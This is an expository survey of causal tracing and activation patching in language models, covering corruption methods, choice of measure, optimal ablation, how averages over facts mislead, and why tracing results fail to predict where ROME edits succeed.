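The safety research group Redwood Research had raised a related objection when it introduced a way of testing proposed mechanisms with activations from other inputs. Its *Causal Scrubbing* notes that Gaussian noise takes a model off distribution and might do nothing where activations are much larger than the noise. To test whether a component matters for a task, the group prefers to insert the component's activation from another randomly chosen input. The inserted value has all the usual properties of that component's activations but is unrelated to the right answer.

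Causal tracing partly addresses the concern about scale, because Meng and colleagues set the noise in proportion to the embeddings. But Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a model can recover the correct completion when the noise is only slightly below the usual three standard deviations. Stronger noise would prevent this, but it moves the input further from the training data.

Many researchers have since moved away from noise. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that generate mathematical formulas, cites Zhang and Nanda as a reason to avoid both noise and zeros. It instead uses averages of ordinary activations, or activations from related inputs.

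### Probability against logit difference

The result depended on more than the choice of corruption. Zhang and Nanda extended the fact experiment to every token. They summed the MLP effects over all layers, then divided the sum at the last subject token by the sum at the middle subject tokens. A ratio above one means that the last subject token had the larger effect.

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
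|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Under both corruptions, probability made the last subject token look far more important than logit difference did. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens together even scored higher than the last one. The table also qualifies the earlier finding that the early site is weaker under replacement. Replacement flattened the peak across layers, but by either measure it made the last subject token stand out more from the middle tokens than noise did.

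*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, rejects probability as a patching measure because it shrinks quickly once a token falls out of the top predictions. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), however, scores attention heads by how much they raise the probability of the expected token.

Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that lower the right answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original right answer's average probability was only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could lower this by at most 0.03, and a head needed an effect of about −0.027 to count as detected. One of the two negative name movers scored −0.022 and went undetected. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads with logit difference, which has no such floor. With noise, the right answer's probability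 was 0.13, which left more room for it to fall, and they detected both heads using probability too.

The problem was clearer under a harsher corruption, which replaced all three names with unrelated ones. The original answer's probability was then about 0.0005, and measuring probability revealed neither negative head, though measuring logit difference still could.

Another advantage of logit difference in this task is that it is unaffected by heads that raise the logits of all names equally. Such a head helps the model produce a name, but doesn't help it choose between John and Mary. It would raise the probability of "Mary" but leave the difference between the two logits unchanged.

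Relative measures can distort the map in the other direction, by exaggerating peaks. For the arithmetic prompts, Zhang and Nanda also tried a score from earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues. One part of it divides the gain in the right answer's probability by that probability in the corrupted run. With invented figures, a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 scores 10 on this part, while an equal rise from 0.10 to 0.11 scores 0.1. The score produced an extremely sharp peak. Much of that sharpness came from the small denominator, since replacement usually leaves the right answer with a tiny probability.

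### Windows of layers

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers at once because restoring single layers had so little effect. If layers contributed independently, the effect of restoring a window of them would equal the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. Zhang and Nanda tested this with the original setup, using noise as the corruption and probability as the measure. The highest effect in the middle layers was 1.40 times the corresponding sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. With other combinations of corruption and measure, the window's effect typically exceeded the sum by at least 20 per cent, so the nonlinearity of probability cannot explain all of the excess.

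They suggest two reasons. Restoring neighbouring layers together may stop corrupted information from passing between them, which restoring one layer cannot do. The layers may also together perform a step that none of them can perform alone. In the second case the larger effect is real, but the whole window produces it, so a peak "at layer 17" in a plot of ten-layer windows is little evidence about layer 17 itself. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and using windows only if the effects are too small to see.

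Windows of layers are still used. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) patches activations between pairs of CounterFact prompts, in blocks of eight layers for a Llama model and nine for a Qwen model. This avoids noise, but it is still hard to attribute the joint effect of a block to a single layer.

### Which token to corrupt

In the name-completion experiments so far, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject. They repeated the experiments but left that mention intact and corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, using either random names or noise. The name movers they found depended more on which mentions they corrupted than on whether they used noise or replaced the names.

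| Tokens corrupted | Measure | Name movers found with replacement | Name movers found with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Second "John" | Probability | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Logit difference | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Probability | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

When the first two names were corrupted and the metric was logit difference, noise and replacement gave identical lists of heads, including both negative name movers. But no list included any S-Inhibition heads, though most of them had shown up before.

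Both results make sense given what each corruption changes. Changing the second "John" changes which name is repeated, so patching traces that information. Changing the first two names instead alters the names themselves, so patching identifies the heads that copy them.

Heimersheim and Nanda list further variants of the same sentence. Swapping the first two names, so that "John and Mary" becomes "Mary and John", changes the position of the indirect object but not the answer. Patching between these two prompts can distinguish heads that respond to a position from heads that respond to a name. Replacing a name so that none is repeated tests the parts of the model that depend on repetition.

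### What token replacement cannot do

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever possible, but it is often impossible because the two prompts must match token by token and names rarely have the same number of tokens. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, filters out pairs with different token counts before computing any attribution. When it generates a replacement, it accepts only single-token words of the same part of speech. Such filters favour short, common names, and facts about them may not be typical of the facts a model has learned. Where no matching name exists, Zhang and Nanda accept noise as an alternative.

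The other limit is that replacing one landmark with another reveals little about how the model handles landmarks in general. In the extreme case, such as a paraphrase, the replacement does not change the answer. *CircuitKIT* logs a warning or stops with an error if given such a pair for attribution patching, because the pair gives no information about what separates a right answer from a wrong one. Noise on the subject destroys more information, including the fact that it is a landmark, so it can reveal components that replacement misses.

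Replacing the name removes the information about the Eiffel Tower but also adds information about another place, so the patching score mixes the two effects.

### Optimal ablation

Ablation means disabling a component of a model, usually by overwriting its activation. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) try to separate two ways this can hurt the model. Deletion is the loss of information that the model needed. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers in a state that never occurred in training. A good measure of a component's importance should count deletion and as little spoofing as possible.

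Their solution is to replace the activation with the constant that does the least harm. If M is the model, A the component and X a random input from the task, the constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X with A set to a), M(X) ) ]

where L measures how far the altered model's output is from the original one and E averages over inputs. Since a* is the same for every input, it cannot carry information about any one of them. Researchers cannot solve for it directly, so Li and Janson start from the component's average activation and adjust it by gradient descent, the procedure used to train models.

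No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. Inserting activations from random inputs, for example, causes a loss that is the average of the losses from many constants, which cannot be lower than the loss from the best one. Both methods delete the same information, so any extra damage from the other method must be spoofing. This argument does not cover Gaussian noise, which is added to the original activation and leaves some of its information in place.

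Li and Janson compared the methods on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as using zeros, 17.7 per cent as much as using activations from random inputs, 33.0 per cent as much as using the mean activation, and 88.9 per cent as much as using activations from a prompt with different names. Among the general-purpose methods, optimal ablation also produced the ranking of components closest to that from different-name prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907. So well-chosen replacement prompts already avoid much of the spoofing, and optimal ablation comes close to their result without needing matched pairs of prompts.

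They also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL on the same kind of facts that Meng and colleagues used, but hid the subject with a trained constant instead of noise. They trained the constant on 60 per cent of the facts. On the rest, the right answer had an average probability of 30.6 per cent with clean input, 12.3 per cent with noise and 8.7 per cent with the constant. The constant therefore hid the subject more thoroughly than noise did, as one would expect if noise leaves part of the subject readable.

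The resulting map was sharper. Restoring attention in layers 30 to 34 at the end of the prompt recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, whereas the highest value for any five-layer window under noise was 20.2 per cent. In windows centred on layers 15 to 23, where attention seems to contribute little to the answer, the average recovery was 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise. Some of the effect in layers 30 to 34 could now be detected without a window, as attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each restored more than 8 per cent by themselves.

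The peak is higher partly because Li and Janson trained the constant to make restoring the component under test as successful as possible, so each component gets its most favourable corruption. The low scores are better evidence than the high ones, because the low-scoring components had the same advantage and still restored almost nothing. These numbers are also for attention at the late site, so they do not establish how high the disputed MLP peak at the last subject token should be.

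Optimal ablation doesn't remove the out-of-distribution problem either. The constant is not the embedding of any word, and Li and Janson acknowledge that every possible value may convey weak information to the model. The constant also depends on the facts used to train it, so the attribution partly depends on which facts were used.

### Models that restore corrupted context by themselves

All these methods treat the corrupted run as missing something, but a model may infer it from what remains. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studied inputs that still allow the same correct answer after words are deleted, replaced or misspelled, and inputs with irrelevant sentences mixed in.

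Garg and Beck trained two small models, with four and ten layers of attention and no MLP layers, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The models saw only intact sequences in training, but the ten-layer one still reached 50 per cent accuracy with 40 per cent of the numbers corrupted. Garg and Beck also tested five public language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science, common-sense and reading questions. They are more cautious about using the word "spontaneous" for these models, because what a model learned in pretraining may help it guess a missing word.

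To track the recovery, they patched clean activations into corrupted runs and recorded the average change in the correct answer's logit per patched position. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching an intact position had the larger effect. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect was at the final position. The five language models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task. Disabling several or all of the attention heads in any one layer hardly reduced the small model's accuracy, so the recovery does not depend on any single layer's heads.

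Garg and Beck did not test causal tracing. Its corruptions differ from the ones they studied, since noise on "Space Needle" may leave the model too little information to work out "Seattle". Applying their results to tracing therefore requires inference, but several points follow fairly directly.

The probability in a corrupted run already reflects any recovery by the model, so a small total effect can mean either that the corrupted words didn't matter or that they did and the model reconstructed them. Dropping prompts with small total effects from an analysis as uninformative would be a mistake, as would reading them as evidence that the model ignored the subject.

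A low score also depends on depth. Restoring a corrupted token in a late layer may do nothing because its information has already moved elsewhere. GPT-2 XL shows a similar shift, from an early site at the corrupted name to a late site at the end of the prompt. The same shift occurs in models with no MLP layers and no stored facts, so it is not by itself evidence about how a model recalls facts. It also does not prove recovery, because anything that affects the answer has to reach the final position, whether the answer is right or wrong. This comparison does not affect the distinctive part of Meng and colleagues' result, which is the larger role of the MLP layers at the early site.

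Recovery matters less for token replacement. When "The Colosseum" replaces "The Eiffel Tower", the sentence is still intact, and "Rome" is the correct answer. With noise, the model may be computing several incompatible continuations at once or relying on the rest of the sentence, and the experimenter cannot tell which from the output.

Garg and Beck moved the state at the final position gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one and compared the actual change in the answer's logit with a linear prediction. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was close for all inputs. At the full corrupted value, its error was several times larger for inputs on which the model failed than for those on which it recovered. Causal tracing needs corruptions that make the model fail, so it may work mostly where effects are least linear. There, the effects of separate patches are least likely to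 add up, and a component's score depends more on what else the experimenter has restored.

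## What an average over many facts conceals

The peak that Meng and colleagues found at the last subject token appears in an average over 1,000 facts, and most later maps are averages too. Averaging makes sense if the model reaches all the answers in roughly the same way, but a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model might complete this with "Sweden" because it learned where Lindgren was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. A researcher who keeps every prompt that the model answers correctly will average over both kinds of completion.

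### Sorting the prompts before tracing

Saynova and colleagues distinguish four situations. In generic language modelling, the model continues a text without stating a fact. In guesswork, it names something of the right type, such as a city, but has no firm basis for it. In heuristic recall, it relies on a surface cue, such as the sound of a name. In exact fact recall, it retrieves a fact it has memorised. They built a separate dataset for each of GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, because models differ in what they have memorised.

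They could not directly observe which situation a prompt belonged to, so they inferred it from the model's behaviour. They first checked that a completion was of the right type, then tested the model's confidence, which they defined as consistency across several paraphrases with the same subject, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". They counted an answer as confident if it was among the three most probable next tokens for at least five paraphrases, and as a guess if it was in the top three for only one.

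Saynova and colleagues then applied three filters to detect shortcuts. The first flags answers that overlap with the subject's name. The second tests for name bias by giving the model a prompt like "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:" and checking whether the original answer is among the ten most probable tokens. The third tests for prompt bias by applying the same top-ten check after replacing the subject with a pronoun, as in "She is a citizen of". Because the filters can miss shortcuts, the researchers also used the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page in 2019 to estimate whether the model was likely to have memorised the fact, treating memorisation as unlikely below 1,000 views.

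For GPT-2 XL, this gave the following groups:

| Group | Where the prompts come from | Example | Completion | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | Nara also enjoyed success in | the | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Little-known subjects, with an answer that appears for only one paraphrase | Sonar Kollektiv originated in | Russia | 3,282 |
| Heuristic recall | Invented names, with a consistent answer that triggers one filter | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of | Ukraine | 8,352 |
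| Exact recall | Well-known subjects, with a consistent, correct answer that triggers no filter | Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore | 1,322 |

Only the exact-recall group requires a correct answer. Sonar Kollektiv comes from Berlin, and Serok Nuvrome does not exist, so the model cannot have memorised anything about him. In every group, the tracing measures the probability of the token the model predicted, whether or not that token is correct.

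### Four groups with different maps

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts from each group with Meng and colleagues' settings and divided each effect by that prompt's total effect. In the exact-recall group, restoring the middle MLP layers at the last subject token had by far the largest effect, and restoring the late site at the end of the prompt had a weaker effect than in the other groups. Meng and colleagues described this same pattern, and no other group showed it as clearly.

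For guesswork, GPT-2 XL had its clearest peak at the late site and a smaller rise at the early site. In the Llama models, the early site was slightly higher. Heuristic recall produced several peaks of similar height, at the subject's tokens in early and middle layers and at the end of the prompt in late layers. Generic prompts had no distinct early site, as one would expect if the model did not need to recall anything about the subject.

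The paper presents these effects as curves but gives numbers for a related experiment, which blocks attention from the last position to other tokens in windows of nine layers. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by about 80 per cent for exact recall, 40 per cent for guesswork and 7 per cent for generic prompts. It made little difference for heuristic recall, where the largest drop, about 20 per cent, came from blocking attention to tokens outside the subject. Geva and colleagues had earlier reported a drop of about 60 per cent for the subject, halfway between the figures for exact recall and guesswork. Saynova and colleagues suspect that this figure is an average over the two.

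Even the heuristic group mixed shortcuts that behaved differently. Blocking attention to the subject raised the answer's probability for prompt bias and slightly lowered it for name bias. This makes sense, because an answer suggested by the wording alone doesn't depend on the subject, while an answer based on the sound of a name does. The two effects partly cancel in the group's average, so a value near zero doesn't mean that the subject was irrelevant to the individual answers.

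To see what a mixed sample would look like, they combined 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses. The average map again had its decisive peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. A researcher who saw only this map would probably conclude that the model recalls facts there, although about two thirds of the prompts came from groups that do not support that conclusion when analysed separately. The mixed average shows that the early site matters for enough of the prompts, or matters strongly enough for some of them, to dominate the mean, but it does not show how many prompts that is.

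The early peak was higher for exact recall than for the mixture, which partly supports Meng and colleagues' account of how models recall facts. But the groups differ in more than how the model reaches its answer. One contains only invented names and another only well-known subjects, and exact-recall answers tend to have higher probabilities. The main results use the most probable completions in each group. When Saynova and colleagues traced the least probable ones instead, the last token of the prompt had larger effects. They acknowledge that tracing alone cannot rule out that the method simply behaves differently on different data.

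### The audit of CounterFact

The study also applied the filters to the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which Saynova and colleagues describe as the basis of the original tracing results. (Meng and colleagues give the number they traced as 1,000.) The filters flagged 510 prompts as possible heuristic recall: 335 for prompt bias, 155 for name bias and 20 for both. Combining the flags with page views gives this breakdown:

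| Wikipedia page views | Shortcut flagged | No shortcut flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 |
| Up to 1,000 | 172 | 193 |

The remaining 28 prompts have no flag and no popularity score. That leaves 478 likely cases of exact recall, or about 40 per cent of the dataset, compared with 42 per cent that may rely on heuristics.

Both counts are uncertain. A flag means a shortcut was available, but the model may also have memorised the fact. The name filter flagged the large majority of the 205 prompts that Saynova and colleagues could check with it, so it does little to separate memorised birthplaces from inferred ones. The filters also miss shortcuts. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 consistent answers about invented subjects that triggered none of the filters, including one linking a fictional Nina Schopenhauer to philosophy. CounterFact has only one prompt per fact, so Saynova and colleagues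 could not test for consistency, and some of the 478 may be lucky guesses.

The total effects give more direct evidence that the dataset is mixed, because they don't depend on page views. For 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the original answer more probable. Eighteen of these were flagged for prompt bias, including prompts ending "is affiliated with the religion of", which the model always completed with "Islam". For another 37, the noise removed less than 40 per cent of the answer's probability. Some of these prompts make the answer obvious, such as "professionally plays the sport of ice". Across the dataset, the share of probability the noise removed had a rank correlation of −0.41 with the prompt-bias flag.

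Eight prompts contain the word "not" because the model wrote part of each prompt itself. One says that a medical association's expertise "is not in the field of", and the model completed it with "medicine". Such a completion counts as correct in the dataset because it contains the right word, even though the full sentence contradicts the fact.

### An average that reverses the ranking

Normalising before averaging gives every prompt equal weight, but it also changes what the average measures and can change which component ranks first.

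Consider an invented dataset with two groups of equal size. In group A, noise on the subject lowers the answer's probability by 0.50. Restoring the MLP outputs at the early site recovers 0.40 of this, and restoring those at the late site recovers nothing. In group B, the noise lowers the probability by only 0.10, and all of the recovery comes from the late site. (The late site here means a few MLP outputs, not the complete final state.)

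| | Total effect | Early site, raw | Late site, raw | Early site, normalised | Late site, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Group B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The early site is four times as important as the late one by raw average, but the late site is more important by normalised average. Both calculations are correct. The raw average measures how many points of probability a component restores per fact, and the normalised average measures the share of the loss it restores. But no fact in the dataset has an early effect of 0.20 or a normalised effect of 0.4, and no fact uses both sites, although either pair of averages could suggest that some do.

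Averaging first and then dividing gives 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67, for the early site and 0.17 for the late one. This keeps the raw ranking because it only rescales both numbers, but the results don't describe either group.

Saynova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their mixed sample. The exact-recall prompts dominated the raw averages, and normalising weakened the peak at the last subject token. They suggest comparing the raw and normalised maps, which should look similar if the model processes all the prompts the same way. A difference may indicate a mixture, but similar maps don't rule one out, because two groups with equal total effects would produce matching maps even if they used entirely different components.

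### Normalising when models differ in confidence

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* normalises each fact before averaging because the damage from noise varies widely between models. Two of its four models are masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using text on both sides. The early site's peak was much lower in the diffusion models than in the two left-to-right models.

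This may be because the diffusion models are less sure of their answers. The paper therefore split each model's facts into thirds by the probability of the right answer on clean input. The peaks below are percentages of the total effect.

| Model | Type | Mean clean probability | Peak, lowest third | Peak, middle third | Peak, highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Left to right | 0.71 | 72.6 | 65.4 | 85.9 |
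| Qwen2.5-7B | Left to right | 0.49 | 72.0 | 68.9 | 77.0 |
| LLaDA-8B | Masked diffusion | 0.54 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 31.0 |
| Dream-7B | Masked diffusion | 0.45 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 52.6 |

The most confident third of facts had the highest peak in every model, so confidence matters. But it cannot explain the whole gap between models, since LLaDA is more confident than Qwen on average and has a far lower peak. The thirds are also relative to each model, so LLaMA's highest third begins at a probability of 0.91 and Dream's at 0.57.

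The study binned the facts by clean probability, from 0.1–0.2 up to 0.9–1.0, and compared each diffusion model with its left-to-right counterpart within each bin. LLaDA's peak was 18 to 57 per cent of LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41 to 72 per cent of Qwen's. These gaps rule out confidence as the sole cause much more convincingly than a comparison of overall means could. The bins do not control for everything, because each model was traced only on facts it answered correctly, and the models may have relied on heuristics to different degrees in answering them.

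The paper concludes from the lower peaks that recall in diffusion models is spread across more layers and positions. That may be right, but an average over facts cannot establish it. If ten facts each depended entirely on a different layer, the average normalised effect would be 0.1 at all ten layers, the same as if every fact depended a little on all ten. The study found that the average peak stayed in the same region in each third, which makes large shifts between confidence levels unlikely. That finding does not show whether individual facts within a third peak at the same layer. Maps for single facts, or the distribution of their peak layers, would distinguish the two cases.

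### When the denominator is close to zero

Normalising fails when corruption hardly changes the output. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.101 in the clean run, 0.100 in the corrupted run and 0.103 in the patched run. The patch raised the probability by only 0.003, but dividing by the 0.001 difference between the clean and corrupted runs gives a normalised effect of 3. A few such prompts can determine the average for a whole dataset.

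The masked diffusion study excluded facts with a clean probability below 0.1 from its bins to avoid small denominators. This removes many of them but not all. A fact with a clean probability of 0.50 and a corrupted probability of 0.49 stays in, even though its denominator, the total effect, is only 0.01. Setting a minimum total effect would address the problem more directly, but it would also remove the prompts on which the subject matters least.

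Saynova and colleagues instead capped normalised effects at 1 and −1. This limits how much each unstable ratio can skew the average, but it doesn't make the ratio meaningful. In the example above, the cap turns 3 into 1, so a prompt that noise barely affected counts as a full recovery, with as much weight as one where the component restored 50 points of probability.

They also divided by the absolute value of the total effect, which changes the sign of the result for prompts where noise makes the answer more likely. If the answer's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.25 under noise and falls back to 0.22 after a patch, their formula gives −0.6 because the patch lowered the probability, while the usual formula gives +0.6 because the patch moved the output towards the clean run. Averages that include such prompts are comparable only between studies that treat the sign the same way.

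Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, met the same problem when tracing how a model weighs conflicting sources. In their prompts, four sources in a workplace discussion estimate a quantity such as customer retention, and one describes a statistical method. Models gave that source nearly as much weight when its statistics were impossible as when they were valid. To find where in the network the description has its effect, Pradhan and Goley added noise to the description's tokens in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and restored them one layer at a time.

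The model's answer is a number, so they measured its expected first digit:

E = sum over d from 0 to 9 of d × P(d)

where P(d) is the probability of digit d. The recovery score is the normalised effect with E as the output measure. If E is 7.00 on clean input, 6.98 under noise and 7.10 after a patch, the score is 0.12 / 0.02, or 6. A small denominator need not even mean that the noise had little effect. A model that is certain of a 6 and one that is torn equally between 4 and 8 both have an expected digit of 6.

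To limit such values, Pradhan and Goley winsorised the scores, which means they raised any score below the 5th percentile to that percentile and lowered any score above the 95th to that percentile. This keeps every prompt in the average, unlike deletion, and still allows scores above 1 if they are common in the data, which a fixed cap would not. It works well if only a few scores are extreme, but if a tenth of the prompts have inflated positive scores, the 95th percentile is itself inflated. The marketing prompts still had the widest variation between conditions, which Pradhan and Goley attribute to near-zero denominators.

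After winsorising, the average curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical. The description mattered most in the lower layers, and the final position mattered most in the upper layers. The similarity fits the models' behaviour, but matching results on individual prompt pairs would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than matching averages.

The breakdown by subgroup is more informative than the pooled curves. The description of the source under study had a large causal effect on the estimate when no other source agreed with it, but almost none when it had majority support. The source is isolated in only 32 of the 224 conditions behind each pooled curve, so the cases with the strongest effect make up just a seventh of the average. The cases with majority support are also likely to have small denominators, since corrupting a description that hardly influences the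 estimate leaves little to recover.

### What an average indirect effect supports

An average indirect effect supports a claim about a population of prompts under one corruption. For example, it can show how much restoring a certain component raises the probability of the answer, on average, when Gaussian noise is added to the subject in prompts like those in the sample. It does not show how the model produced any particular answer. GPT-2 XL may complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" while making little use of the site where the average effect peaks.

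Studying that answer requires tracing that prompt over several draws of noise. The trace shows how restoring each component changes the probability of "Seattle", but whether the model recalled a fact or followed a cue still has to be interpreted. Saynova and colleagues tested how well a single trace distinguishes between such cases by training a small neural network to identify a prompt's group from its tracing effects. The network classified 73 per cent of GPT-2 XL prompts correctly, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. But it misclassified 70 of the 250 exact-recall prompts, usually as heuristic recall. The 73 per cent may also be too high, because different wordings of one fact could appear in both the training and the test data.

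Researchers often report a 95 per cent confidence interval with the average, but this measures uncertainty about the mean and shows little about how much the effect varies between facts. In the two-group example, half the facts have an early effect of 0.40 and half have none, so the standard deviation is 0.20. With 1,000 facts, the standard error is 0.20 / √1,000, or about 0.006. The interval therefore runs from roughly 0.19 to 0.21, and no individual fact has an effect in that range.

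The standard deviation would show that the effects vary across facts, and a histogram would show that the facts form two clusters. For a map of the whole network, reporting how often each component has the largest effect on a prompt would also help, because the component with the highest average effect can have the largest effect on only a few prompts. Scores for connections between components also vary between inputs, so they need the same statistics. If the effects are normalised, readers also need the distribution of total effects and the number of prompts excluded or capped.

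Results by subgroup are most convincing if the researchers define the groups before looking at the traces, as Saynova and colleagues did. Otherwise, they can easily find some division of the data that produces a tidy pattern. Each subgroup also needs enough distinct facts. The 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts in different wordings, so a confidence interval calculated as if 1,000 of these prompts were independent will be too narrow.

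## Editing a fact where tracing points

Meng and colleagues used their average traces to choose which layer's weights to edit to make a model state a different fact. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects, for each fact as well as on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no relationship between a layer's tracing effect and how well editing that layer worked.

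### Comparing a trace with an edit, fact by fact

They worked mainly with GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and took their facts from a tenth of CounterFact. They kept the 652 facts for which the model named the correct object within 36 tokens. For each one, they added noise to the subject, restored the clean MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at one token, and calculated the normalised effect:

tracing effect = [ p(o | s′, r, h) − p(o | s′, r) ] / [ p(o | s, r) − p(o | s′, r) ]

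Here s is the subject, r the relation, o the correct object, s′ the noised subject and h the restored outputs. For each layer, they took the largest effect across the tokens.

They then edited the same facts using ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that Meng and colleagues had designed on the basis of their traces. ROME changes the output matrix W of a single MLP layer, treating it as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key:

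new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The key k represents the subject, and the value v is an output that makes the model give the new object. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. C is calculated from the keys that ordinary text produces, and it limits how much the edit changes the matrix's outputs for those keys.

Each edit aimed to make the model state something false, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. The main measure of success was the rewrite score:

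rewrite score = [ p after(false object) − p before(false object) ] / [ 1 − p before(false object) ]

An edit that raises the false object's probability from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95. Other scores measured whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left outputs about similar subjects unchanged. The researchers tested the edit separately at nine layers, from the first to the last.

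### The layer predicts success, but the trace does not

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with larger effects were slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also pooled the layers and used linear regression to predict the rewrite score. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a regression accounts for.

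| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect accounts for only another 0.1 per cent of the variation.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last. Much of the 94.7 per cent therefore probably reflects failures at the last layer, and the other layers left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing did hardly better where the layer left more variation unexplained. When the researchers fine-tuned a single layer instead of using ROME, the layer accounted for 75.6 per cent of the variation and tracing added 0.2 points. For ROME's paraphrase score, the layer accounted for only 27.9 per cent and tracing added 2.4 points.

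The regression with both predictors treats each layer as a separate category, so it absorbs anything that the average trace reveals about that layer. The 0.1 per cent therefore measures only what the trace of an individual fact adds, and an average trace could still be useful for choosing a layer.

The results were similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with ten-layer windows and with zeros in place of noise. A possible objection is that facts are spread so widely that an edit at any layer changes part of them, so Hase and colleagues looked separately at the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, adding the tracing effect raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929.

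### Making the edit resemble the trace

Because these edits inject a false answer, whereas tracing restores a true one, the researchers also tried four other editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. They used ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads its update over several layers), and fine-tuning of either one or five layers. The table gives the largest gain in R² across the four methods from adding the tracing effect as a predictor alongside the layer.

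| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false object probable | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave under noise | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make the correct object improbable | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make the correct object more probable | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Make the correct object probable even when the subject is noised | 0.032 |

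Fact forcing has little practical use, but it has the same input and goal as tracing. Its largest gain in R², from 0.634 to 0.666, came with fine-tuning five layers and was statistically significant. With ROME the gain was only 0.003. Amplification has the same goal as forcing but uses a clean subject, so the noisy input probably accounts for the difference. Even for fact forcing, Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

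### Where information passes and where weights can override it

Hase and colleagues favour the reading that tracing shows which internal states carry information about the fact during a run, while editing shows which weights someone can alter to change the model's output. The results could also mean that tracing does not find where a model stores facts.

An edit can easily succeed at a layer other than the one tracing points to, because layers add their outputs to a running sum. Suppose a model is asked where the Space Needle is, and layer 5 adds 4 to the score of "Seattle". An edit that makes layer 20 add 10 to the score of "Paris" would change the answer to "Paris", although layer 20 never stored anything about the Space Needle. A trace of the original model that pointed to layer 5 would still be correct.

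ROME's success at nearly every layer fits this account. It also means the main experiment could not have identified the storage layer, even if there was one and causal tracing had correctly located it. The fact erasure experiment doesn't settle the matter either, although removing a fact seems to require finding it. The experiment measured only whether the correct object became less probable, and a later layer can suppress "Seattle" while the stored fact remains intact.

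In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe a more specific way for an edit to succeed in the wrong place. Suppose the activation inside an MLP layer consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, but the layer's output matrix ignores it. The second would push the answer towards "Paris", but it is 0 for both landmarks. Copying the whole activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes (0, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer. Copying only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5). The second number is now above 0, so it pushes the answer towards "Paris" through a pathway the model was not using.

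They show that patching along a single direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. An edit like ROME's can therefore work even if the layer doesn't store the fact, and they suggest this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing. Causal tracing restores whole outputs, so in this example it would correctly give the layer a score of zero.

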